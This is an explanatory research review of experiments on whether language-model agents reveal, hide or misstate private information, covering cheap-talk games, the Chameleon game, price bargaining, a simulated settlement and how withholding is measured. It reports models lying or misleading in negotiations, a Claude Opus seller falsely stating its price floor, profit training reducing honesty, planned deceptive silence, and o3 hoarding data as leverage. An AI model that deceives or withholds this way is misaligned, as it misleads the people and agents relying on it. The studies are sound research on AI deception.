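But stating that a conversation is protected isn't always enough. In an earlier trial with *Diplomacy*, a board game about negotiating alliances, Bottazzi and Park gave some language-model players private talks with the enclave's guarantee. Those players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than players who negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players didn't recognise that they were protected, though the trial didn't test this.

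## Experiments on AI agents whose messages cannot be checked

In theory, a sender that can't prove its claims will be vague about anything on which it and the receiver disagree. Language models often reveal much more than the theory predicts, even in a game they lose by doing so. But when they haggle over a price, they hide and misstate information.

### Exact figures with the bias added

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in a position like that of a branch manager asking head office for a budget. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a receiver one message about it. The receiver's payoff was highest if it chose that number, while the model's was highest if the receiver chose the number plus a stated bias. One version of the prompt gave only these payoffs, another also told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stated that accurate and honest communication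 was important.

With no bias, every model reported the number exactly. This is a simple case of free disclosure, because the sender and receiver want the same thing and the sender loses nothing by sending the message. It is also a much easier task than keeping up with requests in the simulated company.

With a bias, the models usually stated the number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so these messages revealed the exact number.

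The table compares the models' messages with the most informative equilibrium. Information is 1 if the message identifies which twentieth of the range the number is in, and 0 if it conveys nothing. Loss is the average squared distance between the receiver's choice and the choice the sender wanted. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Categories in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information the models sent | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Sender's loss if the receiver learns the exact number |
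|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

The models sent less information as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but they always sent far more than the equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

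A message can reveal a lot and still be dishonest, though. By Kartik's definition, a message of 0.53 is a lie if it claims that the number is 0.53 when it is really 0.52. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so at a bias of 0.01 the models must have inflated nearly all of their reports under that instruction too. But most messages contained only a number, which could have been a recommendation about what the receiver should choose rather than a claim about the true number.

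### Why vagueness did not pay

The experiment had no live receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected the messages, fitted a statistical rule that estimates the number from each message, and treated the estimate as the receiver's choice. Such a rule cancels out any constant exaggeration. If its estimates are right on average, the sender's loss is

sender's loss = receiver's average squared error + bias²

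The sender can't avoid the second term, and vagueness only increases the first. At a bias of 0.12, a sender who followed the equilibrium would lose more than three times as much as one who revealed the exact number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

The statistical rule also removes the branch manager's temptation to exaggerate, because it adapts to however much the sender exaggerates.

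But the models were told only that the receiver would read the message and then choose, not what the rule was, so we can't conclude that they gave exact figures because they had worked out that vagueness would lower their payoff. Adding the bias once is the sender's best strategy if the receiver takes the figure literally, but the sender should add it twice if the receiver will subtract it. The models' reports are therefore what we would expect from a sender who thinks one step ahead and assumes a trusting receiver.

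### Ability and inclination

A model might also send exact figures because it can't work out the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the equilibrium divides the range into a given number of intervals. The models still had to find the boundaries. The table shows how often they named a correct interval containing the number, across the four positive biases.

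| Model | Messages that named a correct interval |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | At most 0.5% |

The first four are reasoning models, and the others are not. The reasoning models could match the theory very closely. With a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5's messages changed at 0.1803 and 0.5118, compared with theoretical boundaries of 0.18 and 0.51. Yet none of these models used the equilibrium without the hint. They mostly understood the conflict of interest, since they correctly stated both sides' preferred choices in 41 of 45 test questions.

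Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play strategically but are not inclined to. The evidence that they can is weaker than this suggests, because the hint supplied the hardest idea, that a sender in this position should report an interval at all. The formula for the interval's boundaries is also standard, so the models may have memorized it from their training text.

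Another test gave the models a hint with two more intervals than the equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 instead tended to send labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have followed the hint without checking whether such an equilibrium existed.

The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, so a model that does not use the equilibrium here gives up nothing. Its exact reports are therefore weak evidence of whether it would reveal as much if doing so increased its loss.

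### Algorithms that learn from the receiver's reaction

The language models never saw how a receiver responded to them, but programs that learn by trial and error do. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), the economists Condorelli and Furlan simulated two such programs playing the same game as sender and receiver. Each program kept a table of how well each choice had worked, and the messages were arbitrary symbols with no meaning at the start. The pair nearly always settled at or near an equilibrium, usually in fewer than a million rounds. Where theory allows some communication but not full revelation, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.

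*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) kept this kind of sender but paired it with a receiver that always knows the sender's current habits and makes the best reply to them. If the two sides want the same thing, babbling breaks down by itself. Suppose no message means anything yet, and by chance the sender uses one message slightly more often when the number is 0.9. The receiver's response to that message then moves slightly towards 0.9. This makes the message more rewarding to send when the number is 0.9, so the sender uses it more often, and its meaning becomes clearer.

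In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the sender's final language achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the benefit of full information. It never reached 100%, because the sender learns by occasionally sending random messages and the receiver allows for this. When the receiver hears the message for 0.1, it chooses a value closer to the middle of the range. A sender with a 0.1 can correct for this by using the message for a lower number, and eventually several numbers near each end of the range share a message. A sender can therefore end up withholding a little information from a receiver it wants to inform, even though revealing it would not hurt the sender. When the sender reduced its rate of random messages very slowly, it nearly always learned to reveal everything.

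Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased sender never settles on any equilibrium unless the bias is tiny compared with the gaps between the possible numbers. In their simulations, the highest numbers share one or a few messages. Below them, almost every number has its own message, but the sender keeps switching to the message for a higher number. The message for the lowest number falls out of use, so the receiver starts to treat it as uninformative and responds with a choice near the middle. The sender then starts using that message for middling numbers, and the cycle continues.

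This is the same escalation that prevents the branch manager from using exact figures. Communication survives here because the receiver keeps up with every change. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who adapted more slowly than the sender would get less information. The receiver in the earlier simulations learned at the same pace as the sender, and it did end up with less information.

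Like the language models, this sender reveals more than is possible in equilibrium. But it exaggerates further whenever that benefits it, whereas the language models added their bias once and had no chance to respond to a receiver who discounted it.

### Giving away the secret in the Chameleon game

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of four language models played *The Chameleon*, a board game that players can lose by saying too much. All four players see the same list of 16 words. Three know which one is the secret word, but the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. The three don't know which of the other players is the chameleon.

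Each player in turn says one word as a clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the players pick someone else and, if caught, can still win by guessing the secret word. The informed players therefore need clues clear enough for them to recognise one another but too obscure for the chameleon to work out the word.

They could do surprisingly well by giving no information at all. Suppose they agree to give the same clue whatever the secret word is, and then vote for whoever spoke first. With N players and K words, they win with probability

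(1/N) × (K − 1)/K

which is 23% with four players and 16 words. Karabag and colleagues also worked out limits for players whose clues depend on the secret word but not on earlier clues. If the clues for any two words are statistically similar, the informed players' chance of winning is at most

1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √(α(K − 1)/K)

Here α is the largest allowed difference between the clues for two words, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if each clue is equally likely for both words. An α of 0.1 gives a limit of 31%. The chameleon then learns little from the clues, but the informed players can't reliably identify the chameleon either.

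For revealing clues, let d be the smallest difference between the clues for any two words, on a scale from 0 for identical to 2 for no overlap. If d is greater than 1, the limit is

6(K − 1) × ((2 − d)/d)^((N − 1)d/(2d − 2))

With four players, this is 0.8% when d is 1.9 but 64% when d is 1.5. In a small group, it therefore rules out success only if the clues are nearly unmistakable. With eight players and a d of 1.5, it falls to 0.1% because the chameleon hears more clues.

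A better strategy uses each clue to rule out some of the words. Suppose there are 15 words, and the players have agreed on a code in which each clue stands for a group of them. The first player names a group of 12 that includes the secret word, and the following players narrow it to 9, then 6, then 3. A chameleon who speaks last has to pick 3 of the remaining 6 words and has an even chance of being exposed by leaving out the secret one. This strategy wins at least a third of the time, but it depends on a code that the language models had no chance to agree on.

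The models did much worse than players who say nothing informative. Each row of the table covers 100 games against a chameleon using the same model, and the last column covers another 100 against GPT-5.

| Informed players | Found the chameleon | Chameleon, once found, guessed the word | Informed players won | Won against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
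| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% | 2% |

GPT-5 found the chameleon in 64% of games but never won, because the chameleon always guessed the word. To beat the 23% benchmark, its clues only had to be obscure enough to keep the chameleon's success rate below about 63%. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 as chameleon guessed the word from the first clue alone about 85% of the time. Later clues revealed less when shown alone, so the players may have become more careful after a clear first clue.

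### Unwilling or unable to conceal

The informed players want to hide the word from the chameleon, so generosity doesn't explain why they reveal too much. Karabag and colleagues examined the internal activity of two models and found a pattern that varied with how revealing the models were told to be. Without such an instruction, Llama 3.1 70B was near the middle of the range. It may have aimed for a balance but underestimated how much the chameleon could infer.

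Telling Llama to be cryptic made its clues more obscure. Once found, the chameleon guessed the word 68% of the time instead of 86%. But the informed players also found the chameleon in only 22% of games instead of 44%, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. The same instruction hardly changed Qwen3's clues. Karabag and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity directly, pushing it further towards concealment than the instructions had. This raised the win rate to 11% for Llama and 18% for Qwen3, still short of 23%.

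*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes a version of Chameleon in which players also talk before voting. The ten models tested were mostly small or old by 2026 standards. The stronger ones usually kept the secret word out of their clues but often said it during the discussion. Five of the ten models gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location.

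Across these ten models, keeping the secret correlated more strongly with scores on a test of tracking what each person in a conversation knows (0.85 and 0.91 in the two games) than with scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.34 to 0.51). The sample is small, but the pattern fits the idea that agents reveal too much because they misjudge what listeners can work out. Clear instructions about what to protect may not be enough to prevent leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of simulated negotiations, agents leaked some private information even when their instructions listed what to keep private and set penalties for disclosing it.

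### Bargaining with private prices

Bargaining agents also have private information, but they treat it very differently. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) paired copies of the same model as buyer and seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer's highest acceptable price is always above the seller's lowest, so a deal can benefit both. For up to six rounds, each sends a message and a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

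Each agent knew its own price limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer or neither also knew the other's. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it came from. Messages carry no fee, but revealing a limit encourages the other agent to push the price towards it. Theory therefore predicts that agents will keep quiet about their limits or misstate them, and that an agent that knows both limits will take most of the gain from trade when the other knows only its own.

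GPT-5.2 read each conversation and scored the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4. An agent scored 0 if it lied about its limit, 1 if it misled the other side without technically lying, and 2 if it only withheld information that would hurt it. More open agents scored higher.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's share of the gain | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
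|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The paper gives average scores, not rates of disclosure, withholding and lying, but the averages set a minimum for misleading conduct. A score below 2 means that the agent lied or misled rather than just staying silent. An agent that scored 2 or more in 63% of negotiations would average at least 1.26. No average in the table is higher than that, so each model must have lied or misled in at least 37% of negotiations. For the lowest average, 1.01, the minimum is about half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare compared with misleading claims.

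One published example of such a lie comes from a negotiation over a loaf of bread in which neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept $1.32 but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the total gain from the trade.

On average, however, knowing more than the other side was a disadvantage. When both agents knew both limits, they split the gain roughly equally. When only one knew both, that agent got 28% to 42% of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opens with an ambitious price and the informed one concedes towards it. An informed agent may also see the midpoint between the two limits as fair and aim for it, while the other asks for as much as it can get.

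*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that agents often worked out early what the other side wanted, but this knowledge didn't reliably get them a better deal. These agents also misled often and still lost out, so misleading the other side is poor evidence of careful strategy.

### What training for profit changed

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used two methods to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its own share of the gain as the reward. The results below are for negotiations in which the trained agent knew both limits and its untrained opponent didn't. They show price changes as a share of the gap between the limits.

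| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in the trained agent's honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | −45% and −46% | −0.35 and −0.36 |
| Seller | +35% and +47% | −0.44 and −0.72 |

Training made agents in both roles better at getting a good price and lowered their honesty scores, although the reward had no term for deception. With the second method, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average when it made a deal.

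Some of the fall in honesty scores may reflect tougher prices more than changes in what the agents said. In one example from the paper, a sale of salt, the untrained seller asks for $5.50 and the trained seller asks for $7.00, but both open with nearly the same message about wanting a fair price. The judge gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained seller a 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. The trained seller's opening message makes no claim about its limit, so unless the seller lied in the second and final round, the judge treated a high price as dishonest.

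Training one model to play both roles against itself also led to an uneven split, which favoured the seller, and caused more negotiations to fail. When only the buyer knew both limits, one of the two methods reduced the total gain from 90% to 83% of what was available.

### Disclosure compared with incentives

The comparison below covers the language models before any extra training.

| Situation | Effect of revealing on the sender's payoff | What the models did |
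|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk with shared interests (Hasani Balyani and colleagues) | Raises it | Revealed the exact number |
| Cheap talk with a bias (Hasani Balyani and colleagues) | Depends on how the receiver reads messages; vagueness didn't pay in this test | Revealed almost everything, with the bias added |
| Chameleon (Karabag and colleagues) | Lowers it if the clue is too clear | Revealed too much and lost |
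| Bargaining (Miceli-Barone and colleagues) | Usually lowers it | Withheld and misled, but didn't profit |

Chameleon is the only clear case of models revealing too much by the sender's own standard. In the biased cheap-talk game, the models revealed more than the equilibrium predicts but lost nothing by it. None of these four situations shows models revealing too little, since bargainers have good reason to hide their limits. Clearer examples of revealing too little come from settings where sharing was free, such as the simulated company, where o3 withheld data its team needed.

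A general tendency towards openness or secrecy can't explain all of these results, and the kind of conversation may matter more. A prompt that supplies a number and asks for a message about it encourages the model to state a number, and a request for a clue encourages a helpful clue. Negotiators usually conceal information, and o3 seems to have treated the simulated company as a place to negotiate. If agents follow such patterns, they will share freely when a task looks like answering a question and hold back when it looks like a negotiation, whether or not sharing would hurt them.

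Chameleon also requires an informed player to use one public word to inform two listeners and mislead a third, whereas a seller in bargaining can hide its limit from its only listener by not mentioning it. A model that is willing to keep a secret could therefore still fail at Chameleon.

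## How withholding is measured and what a sound test needs

An agent that doesn't share a fact may be hiding it, or may have tried to send it and failed. Researchers have measured withholding among AI agents in five main ways, and each can fail to distinguish between these two cases.

| Measure | What it counts | What else could produce the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate (Yadav and colleagues) | Requests that receive a truthful answer | Another agent has already answered, or the sender lost track of the request |
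| Weighted omission (Mahmud and colleagues) | The importance of the attributes a message leaves out | Each claim carries a fee, or the sender writes messages of a habitual length |
| Length gap (Galanis) | Words in the private note minus words in the public comment | Private notes contain calculations and reminders |
| AI judge's labels (Galanis) | Comments that a language model classifies as withholding | The judge makes mistakes, or the comment implies the fact without stating it |
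| Private notes (Yadav and colleagues) | Mentions of leverage or secrecy | The agent is playing a role, or invents a reason because the prompt asks for one |

Some definitions of withholding include a motive. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines strategic withholding as concealing or distorting information to improve one's own payoff. By that definition, agent_5 in the simulated company can't withhold strategically if it has nothing to gain. A study of agents that lose nothing by disclosing information therefore has to count how often they stay silent before looking for the causes.

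The length gap is the weakest of the five measures, because a private justification is naturally longer than a public comment. Telling traders to think about their total payoff widened the gap by less than one word. Galanis acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether traders were unable or unwilling to deceive in more complex ways.

Omission scores can mislead when the system restricts what agents may send. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If the system asks each agent only for the probability that the connectors match, both truthfully answer 50%. An omission score would count both connector types as left out, although the agents answered the question they were asked.

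### Planned silence in a simulated settlement

An agent's private plans can reveal withholding that can't be detected from its messages. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had four copies of GPT-5.4 act as scouts for a settlement that needed food and water for ten rounds. Each scout saw only its own region. Every round, it wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then chose an action such as gathering food.

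The experiment covered 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent's turn in one round), split equally among three sets of goals. In the first set, all four scouts had to ensure the settlement survived. In the second, each had to finish with more resources than the others. In the third, mixed set, two scouts worked for survival, one tried to visit every region, and one competed for resources.

In *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a language model reads the agent's private plan and a label for each message, then decides whether the agent planned to deceive. If the plan mentions keeping something private and the agent sends nothing, the round counts as planned deception. The fifth column below is the product of the third and fourth.

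| Goals | Messages classed as deceptive | Rounds with planned deception | Share of those with no deceptive message | Planned deception with no deceptive message, as a share of all rounds | Messages per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All survival | 28.65% | 4.75% | 61.1% | 2.9% | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 85.2% | 8.6% | 0.74 |
| All competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% | 92.9% | 22.9% | 0.41 |

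Planned withholding of this kind was about eight times as common among competing scouts as among those with a shared goal. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 withholds more when it has something to gain. It doesn't show what GPT-5.4 does when sharing information loses it nothing, because a competing scout that reveals where the food is may lose it to a rival. Even the scouts working for survival had some reason for secrecy, since everyone was told in the rules that survivors would be ranked by their personal gold.

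Counting only deceptive messages would suggest the opposite, that the scouts with a shared goal were the least honest. Part of their high rate comes from the scoring rule, which treats a report about a region the scout never visited as a fabrication. If one scout finds gold and another truthfully passes on the news, the second scout's message counts as deceptive. Scouts with a shared goal sent twice as many messages as competing ones, so they may also have relayed more news.

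The prompt may have raised the rates of planned silence for all three sets of goals. Shi writes that it doesn't mention deception or strategy, but it asks each scout for "your strategy, including what you will/won't share". A scout that might not have thought about secrecy therefore has to consider it. Because the instruction was the same for all three sets of goals, it can't by itself explain the differences between them.

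The judge also never sees what the scout observed. It can therefore count a scout as withholding when the scout plans to keep its next move private and sends nothing, even if its region was empty and it had nothing worth reporting. Most silent rounds involved no planned deception. Competing scouts sent no message in at least 58% of rounds, while planned deception without a deceptive message occurred in only 22.9%, and some of those rounds contained truthful but incomplete messages.

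The results depend heavily on the classifier. An earlier method searched the plans for words such as "private" and "hide", and about 94% of the rounds it flagged were false alarms. Shi estimates from a manual review that the judge's false-positive rate is below 5%. The judge is fairly reliable if this means that fewer than 5% of flagged rounds are false alarms. But if it means that fewer than 5% of honest rounds are flagged, false alarms could account for nearly all the planned deception recorded among scouts with a shared goal.

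An appendix to the thesis gives a rate of 42.35% for planned deception among competing scouts, compared with 24.65% in the main results. The number of messages and the survival rate are the same in both places, so two versions of the classifier probably scored the same games.

Whether agents may stay silent also affects what researchers find. *When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, required agents to announce an intended action before they acted. In the games where agents broke most of their promises, they had usually described the breach in their private plans beforehand. An agent that must speak can carry out such a plan only by making a false or vague announcement, whereas the scouts could say nothing.

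### When an empty answer looks like a choice

A model can also appear to withhold information because the software cut off its answer. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found such a fault when they rechecked their own benchmark of 1,855 games. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program then filled in a fixed move without recording that the model hadn't answered.

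In a bluffing game called Strategic Claim, the program filled in 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded an empty answer as a refusal to cooperate. Blanks made up 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves in that game, although the model had seemed to time its defections cleverly.

The benchmark's theoretical target was wrong too. In Strategic Claim, each player draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. A higher claim scores better, but the other player can challenge it. A challenger gains 4 by catching a bluff and loses 2 by challenging an honest claim. If p is the probability that the claim is a bluff, the expected gain from challenging is

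4p − 2(1 − p)

which is zero when p is one third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. Players with a 3 or less therefore bluff two thirds of the time. The first version of the paper had used a target of 0.340, derived from payoffs that the actual game didn't use.

The models that answered bluffed between 48% and 64% of the time over the course of the game. The moves filled in for models that didn't answer were never bluffs, so they pulled the recorded average down towards the wrong target. By the last two rounds, the recorded bluffing rate among players with a 3 or less had fallen to 0.344, which seemed to confirm the theory.

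The same fault could make a model appear to withhold information in a disclosure experiment, because an empty answer looks the same as a decision to say nothing. It would affect reasoning models most. It can't explain everything o3 did in the simulated company, because o3 wrote openly about using data as leverage. Still, researchers should leave blank answers out of any response rate or report them separately.

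Pechon-Elkins and Chun also corrected their finding that two new descriptions of Strategic Claim eliminated bluffing. Their software had turned missing data into zeros. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description and 65% to 67% with the new ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% with all three. Only the original description included the word "bluff", which may partly explain the change in GPT-4o-mini's rate. A disclosure rate measured with a single prompt could be just as sensitive to wording.

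### Why output is a poor measure of disclosure

How well agents do is an unreliable measure of disclosure, because sharing information doesn't always help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with experiments that controlled how much agents knew about one another in trading, bargaining and auctions. Each agent was told to maximise its own gain. Agents knew the exact values when they had full information, but with less information they knew only, for example, how the others ranked the goods or whether a deal was possible.

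| Setting and model | Share of possible gains achieved with less information | With full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction losses came from tougher pricing. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the item at 70. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller might ask for 50 and the buyer offer 60, so they trade. If each knows the other's figure, the seller might hold out for 65 while the buyer offers only 45, so they don't trade and lose a possible joint gain of 30.

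A team of these agents could therefore achieve less by disclosing more. The objection is weaker for agents with a shared goal. When Erdogan and colleagues gave full information to a mediator that tried to maximise the total gain, the results were close to the best possible. Full information also usually helped in trades with ten kinds of goods, where good exchanges are harder to find.

Even in a cooperative team, poor output doesn't show that anyone withheld a fact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports hidden-profile tasks in which groups of four agents chose between two options. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The weaker groups may have failed to mention their private facts, or mentioned them without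 persuading anyone.

Chu and Shen separate these causes by recording which facts reach the agent that makes the decision. In one test, an agent had to find an entry in a 1,024-entry table. Qwen3.5-27B received the complete table but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With more room to reason, it answered all 25. In another test, the smaller Gemma model often left out its question, so the agent with the table couldn't tell which entry to look up. Neither failure involved deliberate withholding.

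### Silence that comes from a role

An agent may leave out a fact because it is staying in character. When 16 open models played a neurosurgeon and answered questions about their expertise, they disclosed that they were AIs 24% of the time. Telling them to always prioritise honesty raised this to 28%, while telling them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised it to 66%.

Hiding the fact did not affect any payoff, and the models could evidently state it, so the role is the most likely reason they didn't. Something similar may have happened when o3 treated colleagues as trading partners. If so, changing the setting from a company to a plain exchange of numbers should increase sharing, even with the same payoffs. Explicit permission to share might also help, though a model could take the permission as an instruction.

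### A test that varies only the incentive

A better test would keep the same game and change only what the sender gains by disclosing. Suppose the sender plays the five-number disclosure game from the experiments on people, in which it can stay silent but can't lie. The receiver is a program that guesses the true number if the sender discloses it and 2.5 otherwise. The sender knows this, and the game ends after one guess, so no future dealings can affect its choice. The payoffs are

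sender: 10 + k × guess

receiver: 10 − 4 × the distance between the guess and the number

The sender therefore gains k × (number − 2.5) by disclosing. When k is 1, disclosing raises the sender's payoff for numbers above 2.5 and lowers it for numbers below 2.5, and when k is −1, the reverse is true. When k is 0, the sender's payoff is the same whatever it does. In a fourth version, k is also 0, but the sender is instructed to maximise the total payoff of both sides.

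| Number | Sender's gain from disclosing, k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 | Rise in the total payoff, shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 4 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +6 |
| 5 | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | +10 |

Different explanations of an agent's behaviour predict that it will disclose different numbers:

| Explanation | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 | Shared goal |
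|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks its own payoff and prefers honesty when indifferent | 3, 4, 5 | All | 1, 2 | All |
| Seeks its own payoff and prefers the receiver to do badly when indifferent | 3, 4, 5 | None | 1, 2 | All |
| Seeks its own payoff but wrongly thinks disclosing costs 1 point | 4, 5 | None | 1 | All |
| Hides low numbers out of habit, as a salesperson might | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
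| Always shares | All | All | All | All |
| Always tries to share but fails 30% of the time | 70% of each | 70% of each | 70% of each | 70% of each |

When k is 1, a payoff-seeker that prefers honesty, a payoff-seeker with a rival's motives and a salesperson all disclose the same numbers, 60% of the time. Setting k to 0 distinguishes them, because the honest payoff-seeker shares everything, the rival shares nothing and the salesperson still hides a 1 or a 2. The agent that imagines a cost also shares nothing when k is 0, but unlike the rival, it doesn't disclose a 3 when k is 1.

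Real agents may combine these motives, so researchers should report the disclosure rate for each number in each version. About 384 decisions per combination would keep the 95% margin of error within five percentage points. Five numbers and four versions would require 7,680 decisions, each needing only one short reply. This margin holds only if the decisions are independent, so researchers should vary the wording instead of repeating one prompt thousands of times.

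With a scripted receiver, the sender doesn't have to guess how the other side will react. Anthropic tested receivers by scripting the senders instead. An agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, so the researchers knew exactly which reports were false. In the disclosure game, researchers could also replace the receiver with a skeptical program that guesses 1 after silence. With k at 1, a payoff-seeking sender that hid a 2 from the original program should now disclose it, as the unraveling argument predicts.

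Some checks would rule out misunderstandings and technical failures. Researchers could ask the model what the sender earns if it discloses a 2, what it earns if it says nothing, and whether disclosing uses up anything it owns. They should put these questions to separate copies of the model, because answering them first might change its choice. Another version of the experiment could order the sender to disclose. If it does so 98% of the time, technical failures can't explain a 30% rate of silence when disclosure is optional.

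The sender discloses with a single command, so no AI judge has to interpret its message. Private notes on the sender's plan could help explain the results. Researchers should request them in only half of the games, to see whether writing a plan changes how much the sender discloses, and should avoid asking what it intends to hide.

### Records of deployed agents

It is hard to find published records of deployed agents withholding information they could have shared without disadvantage. Erdogan and colleagues describe a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which Claude agents made 186 deals on behalf of about 70 people. Such agents may know the highest price their owner will pay, but they have good reason to keep it secret.

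The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that shared software exploits on a message board and used them in an attack. The foundation says there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. Reporting it might have interfered with the agents' own tasks, so they may have had something to lose by speaking up. To identify cases in a deployed system where an agent withheld information it could have shared without loss, investigators would need logs of what information each agent had, what it sent and what it stood to lose by sending more.
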